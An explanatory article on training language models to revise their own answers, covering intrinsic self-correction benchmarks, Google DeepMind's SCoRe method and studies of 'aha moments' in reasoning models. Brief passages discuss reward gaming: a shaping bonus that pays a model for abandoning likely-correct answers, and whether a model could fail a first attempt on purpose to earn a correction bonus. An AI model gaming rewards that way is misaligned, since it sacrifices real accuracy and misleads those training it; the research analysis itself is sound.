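# Rewarding improvement or rewarding correctness: how language models are trained to correct themselves

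## What does it mean to train a model to correct itself?

Self-correction in language models is the revision by a model of an answer it has just produced. A model's first answer to a hard mathematics or programming problem often contains a mistake. Revising the answer can fix the mistake, but it can also make a correct answer wrong. Researchers have tried to get useful revisions by prompting, which means adding an instruction to look again, and by training, which means changing the model's parameters so that its second answers get better.

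This training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The results depend heavily on how the program scores answers. The simplest score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Another adds a bonus when the model's second attempt at a problem is better than its first. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses such a bonus in SCoRe, a method from Google DeepMind. SCoRe gives the model two attempts at each problem, which is the simplest setting for comparing the two scores.

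### Revision with and without outside help

An attempt is one complete answer to a problem. Intrinsic self-correction means revising an attempt with no outside information about whether it was right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, defined the term because some earlier reports of success had relied on an answer key, which a user would not have. In those experiments, revision stopped as soon as the answer matched the key, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Without the key, one round of revision lowered it to 38.1%.

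A failed software test, a web search and a human critic all supply outside information too, and revising with their help is much easier. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten items. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 18.7% of the problems on its first attempt and 20.8% after five turns of unaided revision. When it was told after each turn which items it had missed, it passed 98.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 31.3% unaided and 75.8% when it could see the checklist but got no advice on how to revise. Finding mistakes seems to be harder than fixing them.

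Whether a model corrects a mistake may also depend on whose mistake it is. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Tsui found that 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they were presented as someone else's text. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%.

Backtracking inside a long chain of reasoning is different from revising an answer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out extensive working before they answer, often including a "Wait" or an "Alternatively" followed by a new line of calculation. This backtracking happens within one attempt and does not automatically carry over to a second. On Lee and colleagues' problems, DeepSeek-R1 used 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after its first turn, with far fewer phrases of checking and correction, and its pass rate went from 8.1% to 7.9% over five turns.

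### The two-attempt procedure

In Kumar and colleagues' setup, the model receives a problem and writes a first attempt. It then receives the problem again, along with that attempt and an instruction, and writes a second attempt. The instruction is the same whether the first attempt was right or wrong. For mathematics, it begins with "There might be an error in the solution above", followed by a request to correct the error, if any, and rewrite the solution.

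One of their examples asks for the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. The first attempt correctly reduces the product to 4 · 6 · 8 = 192, but then gives the remainder of 192 as 1. The second attempt replaces the 8 with its remainder, 1, to get 4 · 6 · 1 = 24, and gives the correct answer, 3. The model received no indication between the two attempts that the first was wrong.

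During training, an answer checker scores the model's attempts. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known solution, and for programming, it runs the code against test cases. There is no checker when the model is in use. The scores influence the model only indirectly and only during training, so it has to learn a way of revising that works without them.

### Measuring a revision

The correction gain is a model's accuracy on its second attempt minus its accuracy on its first. It equals the share of problems that go from wrong to right (fixed) minus the share that go from right to wrong (spoiled), since no other change affects accuracy. Measuring the two shares separately shows where a gain or loss comes from.

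Kumar and colleagues report these numbers for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, before any training for self-correction. First-attempt accuracy was 52.6% and second-attempt accuracy 41.4%, a correction gain of −11.2 points. Revision fixed 4.6% of the problems and spoiled 15.8%. Their test set has 500 problems, so the percentages translate into whole answers:

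| | Second attempt right | Second attempt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt right | 184 | 79 | 263 |
| First attempt wrong | 23 | 214 | 237 |
| Total | 207 | 293 | 500 |

The same table gives two rates that are easy to confuse with the shares above. Of the 237 wrong first answers the model fixed 23, or 9.7%. Of the 263 right ones it spoiled 79, or 30.0%. (The "9.5%" that Kumar and colleagues give in their text as the untrained model's rate of fixing answers is, up to rounding, a fraction of the wrong answers, while the 15.8% in the same sentence is a fraction of all problems.)

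Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, connects the rates to the gain. With $A_1$ for first-attempt accuracy, $F$ for the fraction of wrong answers fixed and $S$ for the fraction of right answers spoiled,

$$\text{gain} = (1 - A_1)\,F - A_1\,S .$$

For Gemini 1.5 Flash this is 0.474 × 0.097 − 0.526 × 0.300, which again comes to −0.112. The formula also shows why accurate models have trouble gaining from revision. Revision breaks even when $F/S$, the rate at which the model fixes wrong answers divided by the rate at which it spoils right ones, equals $A_1/(1-A_1)$. This break-even ratio is about 1.1 at 52.6% accuracy and 9 at 90% accuracy.

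A gain near zero is ambiguous for the same reason. It can mean that the model changed almost nothing, or that it spoiled about as many answers as it fixed. In one of Zhang's runs on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before revision and the same 533 after it, because the procedure kept the first answer almost by default. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216 because it fixed 27 answers and spoiled 31.

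### What prompting alone achieves

The loss in the Gemini example fits what Huang and colleagues had found a year earlier. They had each model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again in light of the review, for up to two rounds. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then 36.5%. GPT-3.5 kept its GSM8K answer about three quarters of the time, but its changes more often turned a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On CommonSenseQA, where GPT-3.5's accuracy fell most, the wrong options often look relevant, and they suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushes it toward one of them.

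Huang and colleagues also criticized the use of weak first prompts. In one constrained writing task, earlier researchers had reported that revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) came close to repeating the test on newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. It used about 100 questions from each of the same three datasets. One of the methods it tested, RCI, is also where Huang and colleagues got the prompts they adapted for two of the datasets. In the table, the 2023 rows show one round of revision in Huang's experiment, and the 2025 row shows the average under RCI. HotpotQA, which asks questions that require combining several facts, was scored more strictly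 in 2023, so only the changes in that column are comparable.

| Accuracy before → after revision (%) | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | 75.9 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 38.1 | 26.0 → 25.0 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 95.5 → 91.5 | 82.0 → 79.5 | 49.0 → 49.0 |
| Average of several models, 2025 | 86.5 → 87.0 | 80.0 → 76.3 | 80.8 → 79.7 |

Changes of about a point mean little on samples of this size. The choice of prompt mattered far more. The Self-Refine prompts raised accuracy on all three datasets, by 5.3, 1.1 and 4.7 points, while a version of Reflexion without outside tools lowered it by 18.8, 16.1 and 11.2 points. But on GSM8K, a single attempt with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 92.0%, slightly above Self-Refine's 91.7%, so Huang's complaint about first prompts may also apply to Self-Refine's gain there.

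On other tasks, somewhat newer models, most from 2025, have done better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found gains in most combinations of model and task, with the largest gains where answers are easy to check. The clearest case is Boolean satisfiability, where the model must find true/false values that make a logical formula true. Finding these values is hard, but checking a candidate only requires substituting it into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and spoiled no correct answers. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a difficult reasoning benchmark, the same model fixed 12.75% and spoiled 13.25%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved only from 80.9% to 82.3% on the open-ended BBEH questions, perhaps because a strong model has fewer errors to fix.

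Other recent tests are less encouraging. Lee and colleagues had 34 models, including GPT-5, revise their answers over five turns without help, and pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy on GSM8K for 10 of 28 open-weight models and on yes/no reading questions for 20 of 28. I would not rely heavily on the GSM8K count.

Qwen2.5-72B scored only 40.9% there on its first attempt. That is low enough that truncated or misread answers probably explain part of the result, and Zhang warns of both problems.

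The wording of the request to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang kept 11 models' first answers to the yes/no questions the same and varied only this request. Average accuracy fell under all five wordings, with the smallest drop under the neutral one. More forceful requests to switch increased the number of correct answers changed to wrong ones by more than they increased the number of wrong answers corrected.

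*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) explains results near zero by suggesting that, on tasks with objective answers, a model revising its answer behaves as if it were answering afresh. A fresh answer is on average as accurate as the first, so about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. By that standard, Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy fell 11.2 points, did worse than if it had ignored its first attempt.

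### Training with a reward

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and concluded that self-correction can work with reliable external feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning, which is further training for that purpose. Reinforcement learning is one way to do that fine-tuning, and describing it takes only a few formulas.

An outcome reward depends only on whether an answer is correct. For an attempt $y$,

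$$r(y) = 1 \text{ if the final answer is correct, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Researchers call such a reward sparse because it gives no credit for intermediate steps. A solution with nine correct steps and an error in the tenth scores the same as gibberish.

The policy gradient turns scores into changes of the model. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces attempt $y$ from input $x$; at the second attempt, $x$ includes the first attempt and the instruction. If $J$ is the average reward, the direction in which to move the parameters is

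$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the change in parameters that makes $y$ more likely, and the reward sets the size of the step. In practice, the algorithm samples some attempts, scores them, and takes the average step. The training is on-policy because the attempts come from the current model, so it trains on its own current mistakes rather than those of an older version. Kumar and colleagues use REINFORCE, the most basic algorithm of this type.

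Estimates from a handful of samples are noisy, and a baseline reduces the noise. It is a number $b$, typically an estimate of the average reward on the problem, which the algorithm subtracts from each score:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, (r(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

Suppose the model solves a problem a quarter of the time and $b = 0.25$. A correct attempt then counts +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25, so training makes wrong attempts less likely, whereas without $b$ they would have no effect. Subtracting $b$ doesn't change the average direction of the update as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled attempt, because probabilities sum to 1 and the log-probability gradients therefore average to zero over the model's own answers. If $b$ equals the model's success rate, as it does here, $r(y) - b$ is always zero on problems the model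 always solves or always fails, so the model learns nothing from them.

The KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference model, usually its own state before this training. The objective becomes

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\, r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\Big],$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the trained model has become twice as likely as the reference to produce some attempt, the logarithm is 0.69, and with $\beta = 0.1$ that attempt loses about 0.07 of its reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one leaves the reward in charge.

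Reward shaping adds a further reward $F$ to the original one in order to guide learning:

$$r'(y) = r(y) + F .$$

Adding $F$ can help when the original reward is sparse, but a careless choice of $F$ can change which behaviour scores best. For example, a model might receive 1 for a correct second answer and an extra 0.3 whenever that answer differs from its first. If its first answer is right 60% of the time, keeping that answer earns 0.6 on average. Switching earns up to 0.4 for correctness plus the 0.3 bonus, or 0.7 in total, so the model can score higher by abandoning answers that are more likely right than wrong.

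The shaping reward in SCoRe depends on whether the model's revision made its answer better or worse. Kumar and colleagues added it to counter behaviour collapse, in which a model trained only on correctness gives the best first answer it can and then hardly changes it.

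## What does rewarding only correct answers teach a model about revising?

Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a correct second attempt and 0 otherwise. A model can earn this reward by writing a first attempt and then improving it, or by writing its best first attempt and then copying it. If the second attempts are equally accurate, both policies get the same reward, so the reward does not favour revising. Kumar and colleagues explain behaviour collapse this way, and in their experiments the model soon learned to leave its answers unchanged.

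In early 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that a model trained to produce long chains of reasoning, and rewarded for correct final answers, had begun to reconsider its own work. This at first seemed to show that such rewards can teach a model to revise. Later studies examined whether the model already did this before training, and how often reconsidering changes an answer.

### Two policies with the same reward

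Suppose two policies each attempt the same 100 training problems twice. One gets 60 right at the first attempt, then corrects another 30 at the second without changing any right answers to wrong ones. The other gets 90 right at the first attempt and repeats all its answers at the second.

| Policy | Right at first attempt | Right at second attempt | Average reward, second attempt only | Average reward, both attempts |
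|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revises | 60 | 90 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Repeats | 90 | 90 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Rewarding the first attempt as well does not help. It favors a policy that repeats its first answer, because that policy is rewarded twice for the same correct answer.

The two policies tie only if the one that repeats its first answer reaches the same final accuracy as the one that revises. This is easiest on the training problems, which a large model can learn to answer directly because it has so many parameters. It has no learned answer to a new problem, so the ability to find and fix a mistake would be more useful there. Kumar and colleagues write that only the revising strategy generalizes to new problems, but their own results suggest that this is too strong. When they rewarded Gemini 1.5 Flash for single attempts only, its first-attempt accuracy on 500 unseen MATH problems rose from 52.6% to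 61.8%, so better first answers do carry over. However, revising still lowered the trained model's accuracy by 2.4 points, to 59.4%.

Kumar and colleagues compare this problem to memorization in meta-learning, the subject of Yin and colleagues' *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019). In meta-learning, a model trains on many small tasks, each with a few solved examples. The model is meant to learn to use the examples, so that it can pick up a new task quickly. But suppose the tasks involve labelling photographs, and cats have the label 1 in every training task. The model can then memorize the label and ignore the examples. It scores perfectly in training but fails on a new task in which cats have the label 2.

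In self-correction, the first attempt has the same role as the solved examples. A model that can answer every training problem directly does not need to learn how to use the first attempt. If anything, the attempt is easier to ignore than the examples, because the model produced it and could often produce it again, whereas the examples contain information the model cannot get elsewhere.

### Training only the second attempt

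Kumar and colleagues tested for collapse by running standard multi-turn reinforcement learning that updated the model only on its second attempts, so they expected the gain in accuracy from the first attempt to the second to grow. But accuracy rose at both attempts, and the gap did not widen. The model also quickly became less likely to change its answer on the second attempt. The first attempts probably improved because the same parameters produce both, so a model that gets better at solving a problem with an earlier attempt in view also gets better at solving it without one.

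Before training, revising its answers lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by 11.2 points, which suggests why the model learned so quickly to copy its first attempts. Copying would have avoided the whole loss without requiring the model to get better at math or to tell right answers from wrong ones.

In the policy gradient, this advantage translates directly into larger updates. With a baseline equal to the average second-attempt reward, 0.414, copying earns 0.526 − 0.414 = +0.112 on average, so training makes it more likely. Revising has to improve a good deal before it can compete. The untrained model fixed wrong answers at about 0.32 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones, and at its first-attempt accuracy the break-even ratio is 1.1. (These are test figures, and the rates on the training problems may have differed somewhat.)

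Copying also removes the examples from which the model could learn to revise. Suppose it now changes only 2% of its answers. In a batch of 512, the size used for MATH, that is about ten changes. At the untrained model's ratio of fixes to spoiled answers, at most about two would be fixes. The algorithm can reinforce only what the model does, so it cannot reinforce a useful revision that the model never makes. Kumar and colleagues call this poor exploration.

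Rewarding only correctness does not always lead to complete collapse, because the result also depends on the model's starting point. One preparatory training stage improved the model's second attempts while keeping its first attempts close to the untrained model's. Training on correctness alone after that stage produced a gain of 2.6 points.

### Training on examples of corrections

A more direct way to teach revision is to show the model good revisions. Supervised fine-tuning does this by training a model to reproduce example texts. Kumar and colleagues tried two versions with Gemini 1.5 Flash, both using text the model had written.

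The first version followed STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. The researchers had the model attempt MATH problems twice, fine-tuned it on the cases in which a wrong first attempt became a right second one, and repeated the process for three rounds. The second version, Pair-SFT, paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem, as if the right one were a revision of the wrong one. They also tried each version with added examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model to leave correct answers alone.

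The results, with the fixed and spoiled shares converted to numbers of problems, were as follows.

| Training | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Gain (points) | Fixed, of 500 | Spoiled, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 23 | 79 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 27 | 98 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 13 | 11 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 27 | 18 |
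| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain STaR model spoiled more answers than the untrained one. The first attempt was wrong in all its training examples, so it never saw a case where the first answer should be kept. Adding such cases cut the spoiled answers from 98 to 11, but it also cut the fixes from 27 to 13. The model seems to have become more reluctant to change anything, with little sign that it got better at recognizing mistakes. Even the best result, plain Pair-SFT's 27 fixes against 18 spoiled answers, is weak evidence of self-correction, because the difference could easily be due to chance.

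One problem with this training is that the examples contain mistakes the model made before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes which mistakes it makes. If the examples mostly show how to fix arithmetic errors, for instance, they are of little use to a model whose remaining mistakes come from misreading the question.

Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the mismatch by having the Pair-SFT model correct two kinds of first attempt. As training went on, it got better at correcting a fixed set of attempts from the untrained model, though only slightly when the problems were outside the training set. Over the same period, it got worse at correcting its own attempts.

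Their programming results, which used the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, show a similar contrast. After Pair-SFT, Gemini could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But when it had to revise its own code on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, its correction gain fell from +3.0 to −1.8 points, and the share of problems it fixed fell from 7.9% to 4.3%. The two tests use different problems, so the comparison is less clean than the one on MATH.

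The other fault, behaviour collapse, appears here without any reinforcement learning. In the extreme case, Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples, none of the 500 answers went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues also measured how much text changed between attempts. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, while the fine-tuned models often made no edits.

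On-policy reinforcement learning removes the mismatch but not the collapse, as the run on second attempts had already shown.

### Checking within one long answer

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training did not include a separate second attempt at each problem. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or solve problems. DeepSeek then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and scores each one relative to the others. The model was rewarded for a correct final answer and for using the required format, but not for checking or revising.

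During training, the answers grew longer and more accurate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an "aha moment" when the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often while reflecting on its work. DeepSeek took this as evidence that a model with the right incentives can develop advanced problem-solving strategies without being taught how. *SRPO* (2025), an account of another large training run, reports a similar change. Its researchers searched the model's responses for phrases of reflection, correction and backtracking, which were rare early in training and became more common as it went on. They concluded that the model had developed the ability to check its own work.

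Both reports rely heavily on the wording of the responses. More frequent use of "wait" could mean that the model had learned to catch mistakes, that it was falling back on an old habit more often, or that it had picked up a phrase common in successful answers.

### Where the checking came from

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, looked for reflection in base models before any reinforcement learning. They gave several models 500 MATH questions, sampled eight responses per question at each of ten randomness settings, and searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". They left out "wait" because it does not reliably indicate reflection. Models from the Qwen2.5 family produced the most reflection phrases, and Llama-3.1-8B produced none. Many attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result had used Qwen2.5 models, so those models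 may well have been producing "aha moments" before reinforcement learning.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek's own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 MATH questions and found that it too produced a fair amount of reflection, including "wait" and "Aha". DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but its reflections did not necessarily coincide with higher accuracy.

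Training may still have added something. Liu and colleagues found that much of the base models' reflection was superficial. It introduced errors into correct work or repeated itself without reaching an answer. They then trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model's responses first got shorter, as it learned to finish in the required format, and then longer, as it made more attempts to reach the target. Liu and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning turns superficial reflection into effective reflection. Reward rose during training, which fits this conclusion, but they did not directly count how many reflections fixed a mistake.

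Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning started from a base model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem math test, rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of the 18 cases. One model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, though its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. It used "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens (word fragments). Other phrases such as "hold on" did not take its place.

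OLMo-3, a model whose developers released every stage of training, began using the word often before reinforcement learning. The word appeared at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the initial training on general text and 4.03 times after the next stage, whose data included worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from 4.9 to 12.4. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own version of GRPO for 400 steps, the rate fell slightly. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not by itself determine whether a model uses the word more.

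They also added the word artificially by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 512 solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait", which brought the word's rate to 7.52 per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model no longer used the word, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. When they seeded the neutral word "Next" in the same way, only 12% of it survived. Training may therefore have been removing an artificial style of writing more than a habit of revising, so the loss of "Wait" may not be behaviour collapse inside a chain of reasoning.

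The OLMo-3 run offers better evidence that outcome rewards can improve checking. Kou and colleagues inserted an arithmetic error into some partial solutions, then had the model continue both these and the unaltered ones. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 47.1% of the cases with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model raised false alarms somewhat more often, but reacted to real errors much more often. The test did not measure whether it then corrected them.

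A small human check found a change in the same direction. Expert readers labelled 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 model before and after training, without knowing which were which. After weighting to represent the full set of responses, the share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One of two AI judges, labelling the same sentences, found a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. The exact shares are uncertain with only 60 sentences, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about studies that depend on an AI judge.

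### How often checking changes an answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured something closer to the correction gain. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another model to find every point where a response reached a possible final answer. Human readers accepted 94% of a sample of these points. The researchers counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection, so they could compare the answers before and after reflection.

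Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would presumably have been more useful.

The 2% figure understates how well the models correct themselves, because it is a share of all reflections, including those on answers that were already right. But the rate on wrong answers seems to be low too. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on reasoning examples, and a wrong answer was followed by a right one at the next step only about 4% to 6% of the time. Increasing the share of training examples with a successful correction from 0% to 100% did not raise this rate, a similar result to those for STaR and Pair-SFT.

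Their comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning bears most directly on outcome rewards. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training raised the accuracy of the first answer in the chain by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. This looks much like the run in which both of Gemini's attempts improved but the gap between them did not. However, unlike DeepSeek-R1-Zero, both models had learned from long reasoning examples before this training. Also, when first answers improve, fewer mistakes remain to fix, so a model may be fixing a modestly larger share of them even if reflection's contribution stays constant.

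Reflection still improved accuracy somewhat. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On the 2025 problems of AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, it fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. Some of the loss may come from stopping too early by mistake, but a drop of a few points on hard problems is larger than the phrase "mostly confirmatory" might suggest.

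d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach within a response, such as abandoning one method for another. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and had GPT-4o label more than a million responses from different points in training. It found a change of approach in about 6.3%, and such changes did not become more common as training went on. For the smallest model, accuracy on mathematics was 14.4% in responses with a change and 32.7% in those without.

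Much of this difference probably arises because models change approach when a problem is hard. Comparing responses to the same problem reduced the difference to about 8 points. The remaining difference does not show that changing approach does harm, since a model is more likely to change when its first approach has already gone wrong. The training was also light, raising the smallest model's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%, so the study is weak evidence of what a run as long as DeepSeek's would do. Its figures for DeepSeek-R1 itself are hard to use, because the text says the model changes approach at a rate of at most 0.25% and a table gives 4.96%.

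d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro got a very different result when they asked for reconsideration explicitly. They queried the small model a second time with an added instruction to reconsider, and accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Across 320,000 pairs of responses, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong.

The low starting accuracy explains much of the apparent conflict with the losses that Huang and colleagues found when they asked stronger models to review their answers. The figures imply that about 23% of wrong answers became right and about 23% of right answers became wrong. A model that changed its answers at these rates but started from Gemini's 52.6% would lose about one percentage point.

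Reflection can also make an answer worse within a single chain of reasoning. Qwen Pilot (2026), a group at Alibaba, trained Qwen2.5-32B with a correctness reward and saw both successful corrections and what it called "Oops moments", in which the model reached the right answer, reflected unnecessarily, and changed it to a wrong one.

### Why one chain and two attempts can give different results

In the two-attempt procedure, the model is asked to revise every first attempt, including the correct ones. If it cannot tell which attempts are wrong, copying the first attempt is a safe response. In a single chain of reasoning, the model can check a step that looks doubtful and otherwise carry on. It can also catch a mistake before it has produced any answer, and a slip in multiplication is easier to fix on the next line than after it has affected the whole solution.

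Kang and colleagues count a correction made before the first candidate answer towards that answer's accuracy, not as reflection, so some of the improvement in first answers after reinforcement learning may come from better backtracking. Similarly, in the two-attempt experiments, a correction within the first attempt would raise that attempt's accuracy and leave fewer errors for the second to fix.

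Within one chain, a check that confirms a right answer leaves the reward at 1, and a check that fails to correct a wrong answer leaves it at 0. Training with a correctness reward therefore does little to discourage useless checking, as long as the response finishes within the length limit and the checks rarely spoil right answers. This may be why so much reflection changes nothing. Gemini's revisions, by contrast, spoiled far more answers than they fixed, so copying the first answer instead brought a large immediate increase in reward.

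The two kinds of study also measure different things. A model can use "wait" more often without improving its answers, or correct itself without using the word. When researchers compare accuracy before and after revision in both settings, the results are closer than reports of "aha moments" suggest. Most of the improvement from outcome rewards is in the first answer. Lee and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek-R1 showed that skill at self-correction within a chain of thought does not always carry over to a separate attempt.

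None of these experiments trained the same base model in both settings, so we can't separate the effect of the format from that of the starting model. I suspect the starting model matters a lot. DeepSeek-V3-Base and OLMo-3 already produced reflections that training could select from and improve, whereas Gemini 1.5 Flash's initial revisions did more harm than good. A reward for correctness reinforces revising when the model's revisions already raise its score. If they lower it, the quickest way to a higher score is to stop revising, and the model then produces too few successful revisions to learn from.

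## How does a bonus for improvement work, and what did it achieve?

SCoRe trains a model in two stages. Stage I improves the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the untrained model would write. Stage II trains both attempts and adds a bonus when the second is better than the first. After this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 60.0% of 500 unseen MATH problems on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. When Kumar and colleagues left out the bonus, the model solved 62.6% on its second attempt, so most of the improvement over the untrained model came from other parts of the training.

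### Stage I: improving only the second attempt

Under a plain correctness reward, a model can raise its second-attempt accuracy by writing better first attempts and copying them. Stage I closes off this route. It rewards only the second attempt and puts a strong KL penalty on changes to the first:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(y_2) - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x_1)} \,\Big].$$

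Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two attempts, $x_1$ is the problem, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. For MATH, Kumar and colleagues set $\beta_2$ to 0.1. They also apply a weaker penalty of 0.01 to both attempts throughout training.

The strong penalty adds up quickly over a long answer. Suppose every token in a 300-token solution becomes 1% more likely than it was under the untrained model. The logarithm of the probability ratio for the whole solution is then about 3, so the penalty subtracts about 0.3 from a maximum reward of 1. The weak penalty would subtract only 0.03.

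In Stage I, the first attempts stay close to the untrained model's, so a model that copies them can earn only about 0.53 on average, judging by the untrained model's test accuracy of 52.6%. It can earn more by fixing wrong answers without spoiling too many right ones, so revising beats copying even though the reward still depends only on correctness.

The training curves fit this reasoning. The gap between the two attempts grew much larger than in standard two-attempt training, and the model kept proposing different answers at the second attempt, whereas the model trained the standard way soon stopped doing so. The drawback is that the first attempt does not improve. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this looks wasteful, since a first attempt with fewer mistakes should lead to a better second one.

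### Stage II: adding the bonus

Stage II drops the strong penalty and rewards both attempts for being correct. The model is now free to improve its first attempts and copy them, so behaviour collapse could return. To prevent this, Kumar and colleagues add the improvement bonus to the second attempt's reward:

$$R_2 = r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the outcome rewards of the two attempts. They recommend a multiplier $\alpha$ above 1 and use 10. This gives four possible outcomes:

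| First → second attempt | Reward for the first | Correctness of the second | Bonus | Total for the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Right → right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Under a plain correctness reward, fixing a wrong answer and keeping a right one both earn 1, while spoiling a right answer and failing to fix a wrong one both earn 0. The bonus raises the reward for a fix to 11 and lowers the reward for spoiling a right answer to −10.

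The bonus counts only towards the second attempt. Leaving out the baseline and the KL penalty, the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r_1 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1) + R_2 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x_2) \,\big],$$

where $x_2$ contains the problem, the first attempt and the instruction to revise. The first term contains $r_1$ and nothing from the second attempt. In other words, the turn discount is 0. A right first attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whatever happens next, so the model gains nothing directly by failing on purpose to set up a profitable correction. Training on the second attempt can still change the first indirectly, through the shared parameters.

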